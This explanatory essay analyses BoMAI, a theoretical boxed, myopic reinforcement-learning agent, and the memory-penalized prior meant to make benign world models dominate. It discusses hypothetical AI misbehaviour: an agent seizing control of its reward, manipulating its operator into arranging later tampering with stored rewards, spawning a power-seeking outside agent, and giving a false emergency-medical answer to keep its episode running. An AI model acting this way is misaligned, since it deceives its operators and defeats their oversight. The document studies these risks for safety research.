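# Memory-penalized priors and whether benign world models come to dominate in BoMAI

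## What is BoMAI, and which belief must its prior rule out?

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is a theoretical design for a general-purpose learning agent that should have no incentive to gain power over the world outside the room where it runs. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proved under stated assumptions that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as a human would, and that it probably ends up without any such incentive. Nobody could build it as written, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a great many alternatives. The safety half of the proof depends on the agent's prior, which is the weight it gives each possible description of the world before it has any data. BoMAI's prior is unusual because it gives less weight to descriptions that need more memory.

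BoMAI is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning that it takes actions, receives observations and numerical rewards, and learns which actions bring more reward. People can get such an agent to learn to do work by rewarding it only for finished work, but an agent capable of seizing control of the reward supply would collect more by doing that. AIXI, an earlier theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has this problem. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the longer journal version of the BoMAI paper, point out that one of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some plan would then let AIXI take over the world and hold down the right key, AIXI would find it and carry it out.

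BoMAI keeps most of AIXI's machinery for learning and tries to remove this incentive.

### World models, priors and posteriors

A world model is a program that takes the agent's actions and gives probabilities for the observations and rewards that follow. BoMAI's actions are short texts on a screen, its observations are short texts that a person types in reply, and each reward is a number between 0 and 1. The program reads the actions one at a time, along with random bits that make its output probabilistic, and writes out an observation and a reward after each action. Its predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far. One world model might simulate the laws of physics in detail, and another might print a reward of 0.5 forever. A world model need not contain anything a person would recognise as a picture of the world, and Cohen and colleagues treat it as a black box.

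BoMAI's guarantees hold only if its set of programs includes the true model, μ, whose predictions match the real probabilities exactly. Nobody knows which program that is, so the set has to be huge.

Each world model ν starts with a positive prior weight w(ν), and all the weights add up to 1. Once there is a history h of actions, observations and rewards, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

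w(ν | h) = w(ν) × (probability ν gave to h) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all models)

Suppose two models start with equal weight, and one gives each reward that arrives half the probability that the other gives it. After ten rewards, it has 1/1024 of the other's weight. If both models instead give the same probability to everything that arrives, their weights always keep their starting ratio.

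The standard choice of starting weights is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in work from 1964. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. With infinitely many programs, the weights must eventually fall, because at most a hundred programs can have a weight of one hundredth or more. The universal prior makes them fall with length, which formalizes the advice to prefer simple explanations. It does not depend on how long a program runs or how much memory it uses. BoMAI's prior also favours simple programs, but it penalizes memory use as well.

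BoMAI plans with a single world model, whereas some Bayesian agents plan with a weighted average of all their models. At the start of each episode (a fixed number of timesteps), BoMAI finds the world model with the highest posterior weight, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, and chooses the actions that bring the most reward according to that model. Only the MAP model influences what BoMAI does, even if another model has almost the same posterior weight.

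### The room, the operator and the mentor

The computer running BoMAI is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types back observations and rewards. Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking it for a promising agenda in cancer research and having an expert operator reward the answer according to how plausible it looks. No information leaves the room while its one door is shut, and the computer has no connection to anything outside. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the computer fills any remaining timesteps with a reward of 0 and a blank observation. There is also a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, at which point the door locks again.

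BoMAI is "myopic" in that it chooses its actions for the current episode's reward alone. Rewards in later episodes count for nothing.

BoMAI can still behave badly inside the box. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a discussion thread that Cohen opened in 2019, the commenter Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI gets more reward by answering no, because an operator who rushes to hospital opens the door and BoMAI receives no reward for the rest of the episode. Cohen conceded the point. The safety claim covers BoMAI's incentives to affect the outside world, not the honesty of its answers or the operator's safety.

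In some episodes, called exploratory episodes, a human mentor chooses all the actions and BoMAI learns from the results. The mentor is a different person from the operator. The probability that an episode is exploratory is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, capped at 1. According to the thread, Cohen uses a human because an agent exploring out of its own curiosity has to try killing everyone, to check whether that unexpectedly earns high reward. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of an exploratory episode shrinks to zero over time.

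Given this setup, Cohen and colleagues prove that the MAP model's predictions approach the true probabilities both when BoMAI follows its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) and when the mentor acts. Predictions about the actions an agent actually takes are on-policy, while predictions about actions it does not take are off-policy. The theorems do not cover off-policy predictions unless the mentor happens to take those actions, so the model could predict the results of BoMAI's usual actions accurately and still be badly wrong about others.

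### An incentive in fact and an incentive in the model

Suppose that in the middle of an episode BoMAI persuades the operator to found a company that will one day control a lot of computers. The operator can't act on this until the door opens, which ends the episode. By then, every reward in that episode has already been given or fixed at zero. The company might well bring BoMAI more reward next year, but BoMAI doesn't consider next year's reward when it chooses its actions now. No chain of events runs from an action in the episode, out into the world, and back to a reward in the same episode, so outside influence is in fact useless to BoMAI.

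But BoMAI plans with its MAP model, which may be wrong about the room. If that model predicts more reward after some outside event, BoMAI will plan to bring about the event, even though the reward would never come. So BoMAI must also "believe" that outside influence is useless, which means only that its MAP model must predict no gain from it.

One commenter in the thread liked this separation and wondered whether it could be reversed, so that the agent believes the box is sealed when it actually leaks. The suggestion shows how much the agent's belief matters, because even in a perfect box, an agent with the wrong MAP model will try to reach the outside.

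Experience solves part of the problem. BoMAI starts out knowing nothing, so its early models will be wrong about many things, possibly including the door. But it will soon see that rewards stop when the door opens, and the mentor can make sure it sees this often. Cohen and colleagues informally expect BoMAI to learn about the door well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The harder part of the problem remains even when BoMAI's on-policy predictions are perfect.

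### The memory-register model

The argument about the door relies on a reward staying fixed once it has been given. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues note that rewards are stored in silicon, "a famously mutable substrate". When the operator types 0.6, the computer stores 0.6 in a memory cell. The number the operator gave and the number in the cell stay equal until somebody changes the cell, and a world model can represent either one as the reward.

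An early draft of the paper contains pseudocode for both models. The true model simulates BoMAI's action, simulates the world until the operator enters an observation and a reward, and outputs those. The other, the memory-register model, simulates the same action in the same world but continues for another year, then outputs what the simulated computer's memory holds for the original timestep. It has to guess BoMAI's actions during that year, and whenever a guess is wrong, it rewinds the simulation to that point and runs it again. This is clumsy, but it is a valid program, and BoMAI's set of models includes it.

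Myopia does not protect against this model. BoMAI cares only about rewards from the current episode, but on the memory-register model those rewards depend on what a memory cell contains next year, long after the door has opened. BoMAI would therefore expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting a process that later alters the cell. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the best plan might be to create another agent outside, have it gain as much power as it can, and have it overwrite the stored rewards with the maximum.

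The table uses invented numbers for an episode in which the operator has asked for a research proposal.

| BoMAI's action | Reward predicted by the true model | Reward predicted by the memory-register model | Reward observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a vague proposal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Give a sound proposal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Give a detailed proposal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trick the operator into having the memory cell altered later | 0.3 | 1.0 | never tried |

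Both models correctly predicted the rewards for BoMAI's first three actions. Suppose the true model started with a weight of 0.02 and the memory-register model with 0.03, and each gave probability 0.9 to every reward that arrived. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by 0.9 three times and then rescales all weights by a common factor, so the ratio between the two stays at 2 to 3. It would still be 2 to 3 after a thousand more honest proposals.

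The plans, however, differ. If BoMAI ranks the true model highest, it writes the detailed proposal and expects a reward of 0.8. If it ranks the memory-register model highest, it tries to manipulate the operator and expects 1.0. The models differ only in the last row, which contains no data.

The mentor does not help much here. Mentor-led episodes make BoMAI's predictions accurate for what the mentor does, but a sensible mentor does not arrange for the computer to be tampered with. Somebody would have to carry out the action in the last row to collect evidence about it.

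Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) later described the difficulty more generally in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. If people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, an agent may conclude that what they liked was the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that".

Earlier work on AIXI found a similar gap with the opposite effect on behaviour. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "dogmatic prior" built around an arbitrary policy. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The twin also gets much more prior weight than the original. The agent cannot tell the two apart while it follows the policy, so it has a strong reason to keep following it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions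 of Optimality* (2015) notes that such an agent may never explore, even though its beliefs about the value of its own policy converge to the truth. Its beliefs about the actions it avoids can therefore stay wrong forever.

The dogmatic twin makes the agent avoid an untried action, so the error is never exposed. The memory-register model instead makes an untried action attractive, so the agent will try it. In the thread, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano based an objection on this difference. He argued that as soon as BoMAI acts on the incentive to tamper, the two models predict different rewards for something that is actually happening, and the wrong one loses weight. This can happen only finitely many times, so after some episode BoMAI would never act on the incentive again, and it would need no special machinery to deal with memory.

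This argument seems right about the limit, and Cohen did not dispute that. Cohen replied that the result should not depend on dangerous behaviour along the way. That is a good reason to want a stronger argument than Christiano's, since "finitely many attempts" to gain power in the outside world could include one that works. A successful attempt would also invalidate the test of the models. If the stored reward changes from 0.3 to 1.0, BoMAI's next update uses a history containing 1.0, and the true model appears to have been wrong. Christiano's argument explicitly assumed no memory corruption, and the BoMAI proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

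Christiano also doubted that dealing with memory would be enough, because many other things are similar enough to the memory cell to cause the same problem.

So the prior has to separate the two models, and it has to favor the true one before BoMAI tries anything. The universal prior might do this by luck, since the MAP model only needs the highest weight and being one bit shorter doubles a program's weight. But the two programs share nearly all of their code, which is a simulation of the world, and differ mainly in the instructions for where and when to read off the reward. The lengths of those instructions depend partly on the programming language, and there is no general reason why the true model's should be shorter. Cohen and colleagues instead looked for a difference in what the programs compute as they run. The memory-register model must simulate events outside the room before it can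 output a reward, while the true model can put off simulating them until the episode is over. This difference helps only if a prior can turn it into a reliable advantage for the true model over a rival that has predicted every reward equally well.

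## How does the prior charge for memory?

Cohen and colleagues run every world model on a machine with two work tapes. The first is infinite, but the model cannot use it while producing observations and rewards. The second is always available, but its length is fixed for each model, and each extra cell lowers that model's prior weight by the same factor. A model that must compute events in the outside world before it can output a reward needs a longer second tape, so it has a lower prior weight.

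### The machine

The machine is a kind of Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealization of a computer. A Turing machine has one or more tapes divided into cells, a head on each tape that handles one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The world model's program is a fixed table of rules that determines, from the current state and the symbols under the heads, what the heads write, where they move and which state comes next.

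Cohen and colleagues give the machine five tapes and two phases. In the episode phase, it predicts the observations and rewards of one episode. The inter-episode phase runs between that episode and the next.

| Tape | Contents | In the episode phase | In the inter-episode phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tape | BoMAI's actions, in order | The head reads and can move right | The head reads; moving right starts the next episode |
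| Noise tape | Endless random bits | The head reads and can move right | The same |
| Output tape | Observations and rewards, in binary | The head writes and can move right | The head cannot write or move |
| Bounded work tape | ℓ binary cells | The head reads, writes and moves both ways | The same |
| Unbounded work tape | Endless binary cells | The head cannot move | The head reads, writes and moves both ways |

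Suppose a model reads one random bit from the noise tape, then writes a reward of 0.6 if the bit is 0 and 0.8 if it is 1. The model gives each reward a probability of one half.

Each time the action head advances, whatever the machine has written on the output tape since the last advance counts as one observation and one reward. Some machines get stuck and never read another action. Cohen and colleagues treat such a machine as predicting a reward of 0 and a special observation that the operator cannot enter, so the operator's next message rules it out.

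The input and output tapes don't count as memory, and the machine can't use them as memory. The two input heads only read and only move right, so a model that will need an earlier action again has to copy it to a work tape. The output head only writes. This arrangement is usual in the theory of memory-limited computation. Bauwens, Gács and colleagues (2020) explain in *Inequalities for space-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* that if the input and output were on the work tape, every computation would use at least as much space as their combined length. BoMAI's list of actions grows forever, so every model would then eventually need unlimited memory.

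### One full cycle

Suppose an episode has three timesteps and the machine is running the true model. It starts in the inter-episode phase with the action head on a dummy action. It can use both work tapes for any length of time, but it can't output anything. It might simulate the world up to the moment the operator sits down and the door locks, then write a description of the room on the bounded tape.

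The episode phase begins when the action head moves to the first real action. From then on, the head of the unbounded tape cannot move. The machine reads the action, uses the bounded tape to compute the operator's response, and writes an observation and a reward. It does the same for the second and third actions.

When the machine tries to move the action head past the third action, the head stays in place and the inter-episode phase begins. The output head can no longer write, so it must already have written the third reward. The machine can now use the unbounded tape again. It can copy the final state of the room onto that tape, then simulate the operator walking out and the consequences as far as it needs to. The next episode starts when the machine moves the action head.

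During the episode phase, the machine can read only one cell of the unbounded tape, the one where its head stopped, and that cell holds a single bit. The machine can't use any other information in the model about the outside world until the episode ends, unless it copied that information to the bounded tape beforehand.

### A frozen outside world

While the door is locked, nothing that happens outside can affect the observations and rewards inside. The true model can therefore keep its description of the outside world as it was when the episode began, and compute later what happened there in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues call this modelling the outside world as "frozen". It loses no accuracy, because only the order of the calculations changes. If BoMAI plans with such a model, it expects no gain from changing the outside world, because the model simulates outside events only after writing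 all the episode's rewards to the output tape.

The machine has an endless tape, even though the aim is to penalize memory, because BoMAI's guarantees need the true model to be in the set. Between episodes the operator goes home and comes back with new things to say, which can depend on anything in the outside world. There may be no limit to how much memory it takes to keep track of all that. Within an episode there is a limit, because the contents of one room can be in only a finite number of configurations.

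The memory-register model can't postpone simulating the outside world in this way. Before it can write a reward, it has to compute whether anything will alter the memory cell over the following year, which depends on what the operator does after leaving and its consequences. The unbounded tape becomes usable only when it is too late to write the reward. So the model has to copy enough information about the outside world to the bounded tape before the episode starts, then simulate the coming year there alongside the room. Unless there is a shortcut, it needs a longer bounded tape than the true model does.

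### The price of a cell

BoMAI's set of world models pairs every rule table with every possible length ℓ of the bounded tape. The prior weight of a pair is

w(ν) ∝ β^ℓ × (a factor that depends on the program)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra cell multiplies the weight by β.

The penalty depends on the length of the tape, whether or not the program uses all of it. If a program needs 1,000 cells, pairing it with a 1,000-cell tape gives exactly the same predictions as pairing it with a 5,000-cell tape, and the shorter pair has much more weight. With a 900-cell tape, the head stays where it is when it tries to move off the end. The program doesn't crash, but its calculation will probably go wrong, and the model will lose weight as its predictions fail.

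The original version of the paper does not specify the program factor, but Cohen and colleagues require the prior to have finite entropy, which formally expresses the idea that BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn.

Suppose the true model needs 1,000 cells, the memory-register model needs 1,200, and β is 0.9. The 200 extra cells multiply the memory-register model's weight by

0.9^200 ≈ 0.0000000007

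or about 7 in 10 billion. In the earlier example, the memory-register model started with one and a half times the true model's weight. With this penalty on top, it would start with about a billionth of it, and honest episodes would not change that ratio.

A shorter program could make up the difference. Suppose the program factor is the universal prior, under which each bit saved doubles a program's weight. Saving 30 bits multiplies the weight by about a billion, which brings the memory-register model up to three quarters of the true model's weight, and saving 31 puts it ahead. Thirty bits is a small saving, less than four characters of ordinary computer text.

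Each extra cell lowers a program's prior weight as much as log₂(1/β) extra bits of length would. At β = 0.9 that is about 0.15 bits, so a program that is one bit shorter can use six or seven more cells and keep about the same weight. The 200 extra cells are equivalent to only about 3 bits at β = 0.99, and to 200 bits at β = 0.5.

### What the prior does not charge for

The prior does not penalize running time, so a model can take a trillion steps to produce each reward as long as it fits in its ℓ cells. This matters because a program can often save memory by recalculating something each time instead of storing it. Earlier "speed priors" penalize time, and Cohen and colleagues present theirs as a related prior that penalizes space.

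The prior also doesn't penalize the time or memory a model uses between episodes. The true model needs this exemption, but it applies to every model, so any model can do unlimited computation to prepare for the next episode, provided the results fit on the bounded tape. Random bits aren't penalized either, although the machine has to store any that it uses more than once.

In the original version, β^ℓ also doesn't count the machine's internal states. A machine can store information in its current state, so with 1,024 states it can hold 10 bits without using any tape, and each doubling of the number of states adds one more bit. A memory-register model could therefore keep all its extra information in its states and use no more tape than the true model. It would need an enormous number of states, since 200 extra bits require 2^200 times as many. The program factor might make such a machine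 very unlikely, but that depends on a formula the original version doesn't give. The machine would have almost no weight if the factor falls with the size of the rule table, but a huge table with a regular pattern could still have substantial weight if the factor falls with the length of the table's shortest description.

### The 2021 version

The 2021 version closes this gap. The tapes and phases are the same, but Cohen and colleagues now define a model's space as

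Space(ν) = ℓ + log₂ S

where S is the number of internal states. A machine with 1,000 cells and 1,024 states has a space of 1,010. Moving 200 bits from the tape into the states no longer saves anything, because ℓ falls by 200 and log₂ S rises by 200.

They also fill in the program factor:

w(ν) ∝ β^Space(ν) ÷ (S² × N_S)

Here N_S is the number of different machines with S states. Dividing by N_S splits a fixed amount of weight among the machines with S states, and dividing by S² makes that amount shrink as S grows. Machines with fewer states therefore start with more weight, which is how this prior favors simple programs. The explicit formula lets Cohen and colleagues prove that the entropy is finite, which the original version only required.

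The new factor is strong. A rule table needs an entry for every combination of a state and the symbols that the machine can read from its two input tapes and two work tapes. Even if BoMAI had only two possible actions, each state would need 16 entries. In a machine with 1,000 states, each entry needs about 10 bits just to name the next state. A memory-register model with one state fewer than the true model would therefore gain the equivalent of about 160 bits, but lose only 30 for its 200 extra cells at β = 0.9. BoMAI's actions are really whole texts, so the true gain would be vastly larger. This makes a β of 0.9 a very mild penalty under this prior.

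The table of notation in the 2021 version still gives the old formula, with β^ℓ and an unspecified program factor. The main text and the entropy proof use the new formula, so the table entry is probably a leftover.

### Space-bounded information theory

The 2021 version describes the prior as an application of space-constrained algorithmic information theory. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a string of symbols by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million coin flips almost certainly have a much higher complexity than a million ones in a row.

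Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, ignores how hard that program is to run. Kolmogorov noted this drawback in the 1965 paper that introduced the measure. A very short program may take an absurdly long time to print its string. One remedy is to count only programs that stay within some limit. Bauwens and colleagues define the space-bounded complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it using at most s memory cells. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity is computable. A machine with limited memory has only finitely many configurations, so if it runs long enough without finishing, it must be in a loop.

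Cohen and colleagues cite two earlier treatments of the subject, a 1986 doctoral thesis by Longpré and a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Li and Vitányi's 1989 survey, *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, sorts strings by simultaneous limits on program length, running time, and work-tape space. Raising any of these limits far enough lets in new strings, a result that *Lecture 9. Resource bounded KC* credits to the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis. According to Li and Vitányi, Longpré showed that strings random relative to a given space bound pass every statistical test that uses less space. A program with too little memory therefore cannot detect some patterns. BoMAI's prior relies on a similar idea, that a model with too little memory cannot keep track of both the room and the outside world.

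The earlier definitions exclude every program that exceeds a memory limit, whereas BoMAI's prior allows any amount of memory but gives less weight to programs that use more. It also penalizes memory use in only part of the computation, which is the purpose of the two phases. Cohen and colleagues sketch a general-purpose version without the phases, the action tape or the unbounded tape. In that version, a string's complexity is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a machine drawn at random from the prior prints the string. They leave its properties for others to investigate. *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (2025) comes closer to BoMAI's alternation of actions and responses. It deals with programs that carry out a series of tasks within a space bound, producing one output from each input.

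Computer scientists usually measure space only up to a constant factor, which is too imprecise here because doubling ℓ squares β^ℓ. The choice of alphabet also matters. A cell that can hold any of 16 symbols stores 4 bits, so counting cells would include only a quarter of the machine's memory in the penalty. For this reason, Bauwens and colleagues multiply the number of cells by the logarithm of the alphabet's size. BoMAI's work tapes are binary, so they don't need this correction.

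Other details of the machine still slightly affect how much space a computation uses. Simulating a machine with several tapes on one with fewer takes on the order of log s extra cells for a computation that uses s cells. For 1,000 cells, that means about 10 more, or a small multiple of 10. Ten extra cells cut a model's weight to about a third at β = 0.9, but by a factor of 10^30 at β = 0.001. Changing the machine would affect both the true model and its rivals, though not necessarily by the same number of cells, and a difference of even a few cells matters more when the penalty is harsher.

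## What does the theorem prove, and where does it use the assumption?

Cohen and colleagues prove two facts about BoMAI's MAP model without assuming anything about harmful models. The MAP model eventually becomes accurate, and if the memory penalty is severe enough, it probably ends up using no more memory than the true model. A model is benign if its rewards match some real-world quantity that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The two facts don't guarantee that the MAP model is benign, so Cohen and colleagues also assume that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model uses more memory than the true one.

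### What counts as accurate

The measure of accuracy is total variation distance, the largest disagreement between two sets of probabilities about any single event. Take the history h before episode i, and a policy π that chooses the actions. A world model ν is ε-accurate on-policy after i if

|P_μ(A | h) − P_ν(A | h)| ≤ ε for every event A

Here P_μ gives the real probabilities when π chooses the actions, and P_ν gives the probabilities according to ν. The event A can be anything in the infinite future of actions, observations and rewards, such as the next reward being 0.6 or the operator never typing a certain word.

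This standard is very strict, because a small error that never goes away disqualifies a model. Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin in every episode and types in the result, and ν gives heads a probability of 0.51. For a single toss, ν is off by only 0.01. But ν assigns probability 1 to 51% of tosses being heads in the long run, and the true probability of that is 0, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. By contrast, a model that assigns probability 0 to an event with a 1% chance of ever happening, and otherwise matches the truth, has a distance of 0.01.

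The policy π covers both BoMAI's own plans and the mentor's choices in exploratory episodes. An action that π never takes adds nothing to the distance, however wrong ν's predictions about it are, so an ε-accurate model can still be dangerous.

### The Space Requirements Assumption

Cohen and colleagues assume the following for every sufficiently small ε. With probability 1, in every episode i,

if ν is non-benign and ε-accurate on-policy after i, then Space(ν) > Space(μ)

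A non-benign model can't predict well enough without using more memory than the true model. Intuitively, any accurate model has to track the room, and a non-benign one also has to track something outside it.

The assumption covers every accurate non-benign model, including kinds nobody has thought of, so a single exception would make it false. The strict definition of accuracy helps, because it leaves fewer models that could be exceptions. Inaccurate models aren't covered, so a crude program that bases its rewards on a rough sketch of the outside world could be tiny without violating the assumption. Any margin is enough, even one extra cell.

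Many programs match the real probabilities exactly, since giving any one of them a longer tape than it needs produces another. The assumption is most plausible if μ is the smallest of these programs, because a padded version of μ could easily be larger than some non-benign alternative. The assumption also implies that μ is benign, because μ is perfectly accurate and, if it were non-benign, would have to use more space than itself.

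### Lemma 1: large models probably lose

Lemma 1, which became Lemma 4 in the 2021 version, is about memory alone. As β shrinks towards 0, the probability of the following approaches 1:

from some episode onwards, Space(MAP model) ≤ Space(μ)

This holds whatever policy chooses the actions.

Infinitely many models are larger than μ, so it isn't enough to show that each one eventually falls behind μ, because a different one might be ahead in each episode. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, handled a similar problem by lumping infinitely many complicated models together, and Cohen and colleagues do the same with the larger models.

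The proof combines all the models larger than μ into a single model, ρ. The prior weight of ρ is the sum of its members' prior weights, and the probability it gives to a history is the weighted average of the probabilities its members give. By Bayes' rule, its posterior weight is then the sum of its members' posterior weights. So if μ has more posterior weight than ρ, it has more than any larger model, and none of them can be the MAP model.

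Cohen and colleagues also state the converse, that the pool has less weight than μ whenever the MAP model is no larger than μ. This isn't always true. Three larger models with weights of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 have a combined weight of 0.45, which is more than a true model with 0.3, even though each has less weight than the true model. The mistake doesn't affect the proof, which needs only the direction that holds.

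The pool can gain on μ only by giving higher probability to what actually happens. Its progress is measured by the likelihood ratio

R = (probability ρ gave to the history) ÷ (probability μ gave to the history)

which starts at 1. Suppose the next observation can take two values. The true model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the pool gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio is then multiplied by either 1.6 or 0.4. Because μ's probabilities are the real ones, the two outcomes are equally likely, and the average multiplier is exactly 1. The same calculation works for any observation and any probabilities, so the ratio can rise by luck, but on average it never grows.

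If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, its chance of being c or more is at most 1/c, for any positive number c. For example, its chance of being 100 or more is at most 1%, because a greater chance would by itself push the average above 1. Hutter proves that the probability that R is at least c infinitely often is also at most 1/c. With probability 1, R converges to a final value, and R can be at least c infinitely often only if that value is at least c. The final value is also never negative and averages at most 1, so the same bound applies to it.

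The last step is to shrink β. Every model in the pool uses more space than μ, so its prior weight relative to μ's has a positive power of β as a factor. The pool's total weight relative to μ's therefore approaches 0 as β does. For a small enough β, which depends on the true model, μ starts with more than c times the pool's weight. The pool can then overtake μ only if its likelihood ratio against μ exceeds c. The probability that this happens infinitely often is at most 1/c, and c can be arbitrarily large.

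A standard inequality for ratios of this kind gives a stronger result than the lemma claims. The probability that R *ever* reaches c is also at most 1/c. So, with the same β, the probability that no model larger than μ is the MAP model in any episode, including the first, is at least 1 − 1/c.

### The Eventual Benignity Theorem

The theorem states that, under the Space Requirements Assumption, the probability of the following approaches 1 as β approaches 0:

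from some episode onwards, the MAP model is benign

Besides Lemma 1 and the assumption, the proof needs the MAP model to become ε-accurate. This comes from Hutter, who studied a predictor that always uses the model giving the shortest combined description of itself and the data. If each model's description is log₂(1/w) bits long, where w is its prior weight, that model is the MAP model. Hutter proved that the total variation distance between the MAP model and the truth goes to zero with probability 1. The set of models has to be countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and include the truth. The world doesn't have to be stable or repetitive, and mistakes in it can be irreversible.

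Hutter compares each model with μ by the ratio of the model's likelihood to μ's. If the ratio falls to zero, μ eventually overtakes that model for good. If it settles at a positive number, the model's predictions about the entire remaining future must converge to μ's, which Hutter derives from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. So with finitely many models, only those whose predictions are approaching μ's can still lead late on. For infinitely many, Hutter pools all but the first m. If m is large enough, the pool has so little weight that it probably never leads after some point, and the finite argument applies to the first m models.

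Hutter's theorem is about predicting a sequence, but BoMAI chooses actions. Cohen and colleagues therefore imagine an outside observer who predicts the whole record of actions, observations and rewards, knowing how BoMAI selects its actions. The probabilities of the actions are the same under every world model, so they cancel out in Bayes' rule. The observer and BoMAI therefore always have the same MAP model, so Hutter's theorem applies to it.

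The proof then combines three facts, for an ε small enough to satisfy the assumption.

| Fact | Reason | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| From some episode onwards, the MAP model is ε-accurate | Hutter's theorem | 1 |
| From some episode onwards, the MAP model uses no more space than μ | Lemma 1 | At least 1 − 1/c |
| Every non-benign, ε-accurate model uses more space than μ | Space Requirements Assumption | 1 |

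Suppose all three facts hold in some history, and the MAP model is non-benign in an episode late enough for both of the "from some episode onwards" facts to apply. The model is ε-accurate, so by the assumption it uses more space than μ. But by Lemma 1 it uses no more space than μ, a contradiction. The MAP model is therefore benign in every such episode. All three facts hold together with probability at least 1 − 1/c, and shrinking β brings this probability arbitrarily close to 1.

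The proof uses the assumption only once, to infer that a non-benign MAP model would be too large. The conclusion depends on that inference because a severe penalty favors the smallest accurate model, whether or not it is benign. If the smallest model that stays accurate under BoMAI's policy were non-benign, and every accurate benign model needed at least one more cell, the same steps would prove that a small β probably makes the MAP model non-benign in the end.

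### A fixed penalty and growing evidence

A prior that favors small models so strongly might seem likely to leave BoMAI with a small but wrong one. It doesn't in the long run, because BoMAI applies the penalty once and the evidence keeps accumulating. The posterior odds of a model ν against the true model are

β^(Space(ν) − Space(μ)) × (ratio of their program factors) × (likelihood ratio)

and only the likelihood ratio changes over time.

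Suppose ν uses 200 fewer cells than the true model μ, the program factors are equal, and β is 0.5. Then ν starts with 2^200 times μ's weight, which is more than 10^60. But if ν typically assigns half as much probability as μ to what happens at each timestep, their weights are equal after 200 timesteps, and after 400, μ has 2^200 times ν's weight. A harsher penalty would make ν's lead last longer, but μ would still catch up after a finite number of timesteps.

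If a model ν stops making mistakes, however, its likelihood ratio to μ stops changing. For example, if ν gives one early observation an eighth of the probability that μ does and agrees with μ from then on, the ratio stays at 1/8. The prior odds and that factor of 8 then determine which model has the higher posterior probability. So the penalty has a permanent effect only among models that keep predicting equally well, such as the true model and the memory-register model when nobody has tampered with anything.

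### What "eventually" and "probably" mean

"Eventually" means that there is some episode after which the MAP model is always benign. That episode depends on what happens, and the theorem gives no way to calculate it or to recognize that it has passed. This limitation comes from predicting the whole future. Hutter gives the example of a world that produces n ones followed by zeros forever, and a simpler model that predicts ones forever. Nothing contradicts the simpler model for n steps, and n can be any number. For predictions a fixed number of steps ahead, Hutter gives an upper bound on the total expected error over all time, which is 21 times the number of steps ahead divided by w(μ), the prior weight of the true model. But the true model of the world would have a tiny prior weight, so the bound is extremely large.

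BoMAI may also never settle on one model. Hutter describes a coin with a fixed bias and a rival model in which the bias changes from toss to toss, moving above and below the true value by less and less. The likelihood ratio can keep oscillating, so the model in the lead never stops changing. The theorem allows this as long as every model that leads after some point is benign.

"Probably" is needed because a large model can be right by chance. Suppose a non-benign model, larger than μ, has the results of seven fair coin tosses written into it. The chance that all seven are right is 1/128. If they are, the model gave probability 1 to a sequence that μ, the true model, gave 1/128, so its weight relative to μ's rises by a factor of 128. If it then makes the same predictions as μ about everything that happens, it keeps that gain forever. If μ started with only 100 times its weight, the non-benign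 model therefore stays ahead permanently. A smaller β gives μ a bigger initial lead, so more tosses would have to match, but the chance of this never reaches zero.

The probability therefore applies to BoMAI's whole lifetime, not to individual episodes. If c is 100, there is at most a 1% chance that the MAP model will be non-benign infinitely often. This is why Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "probably asymptotically unambitious". In their 2019 draft, they had made a stronger claim, that eventual benignity has probability 1 for every β below some threshold.

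The theorem also covers only the MAP model. It would hold if one benign model had 10% of the posterior weight and a thousand non-benign models shared the other 90%, as long as none of them had more than 10%. That is enough for BoMAI, but not for an agent that planned with a weighted average of its models.

The proof of Lemma 1 does constrain total weight. When the lemma's conclusion holds for the reason given in the proof, μ alone has more weight than all the larger models combined. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, those larger models include every accurate non-benign model. So the case where non-benign models hold 90% of the weight could arise only if many of them were small and still inaccurate, and evidence keeps reducing the weight of such models.

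### Does the result need a penalty at all?

In the 2019 thread, Paul Christiano objected that BoMAI can act on a false incentive only finitely many times, because each attempt lowers the wrong model's weight. In effect, he argued that the accuracy half of the proof is enough. By Hutter's theorem, the MAP model can overestimate the reward from BoMAI's own plan by any given margin only finitely often. This is true for every β and requires neither Lemma 1 nor the Space Requirements Assumption.

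Christiano also considered a model that predicts too little reward for some action, so BoMAI never tries it. If the mentor takes that action, exploratory episodes will expose the error. If the model's predictions are correct for everything the mentor does, it can't make BoMAI do worse than the mentor.

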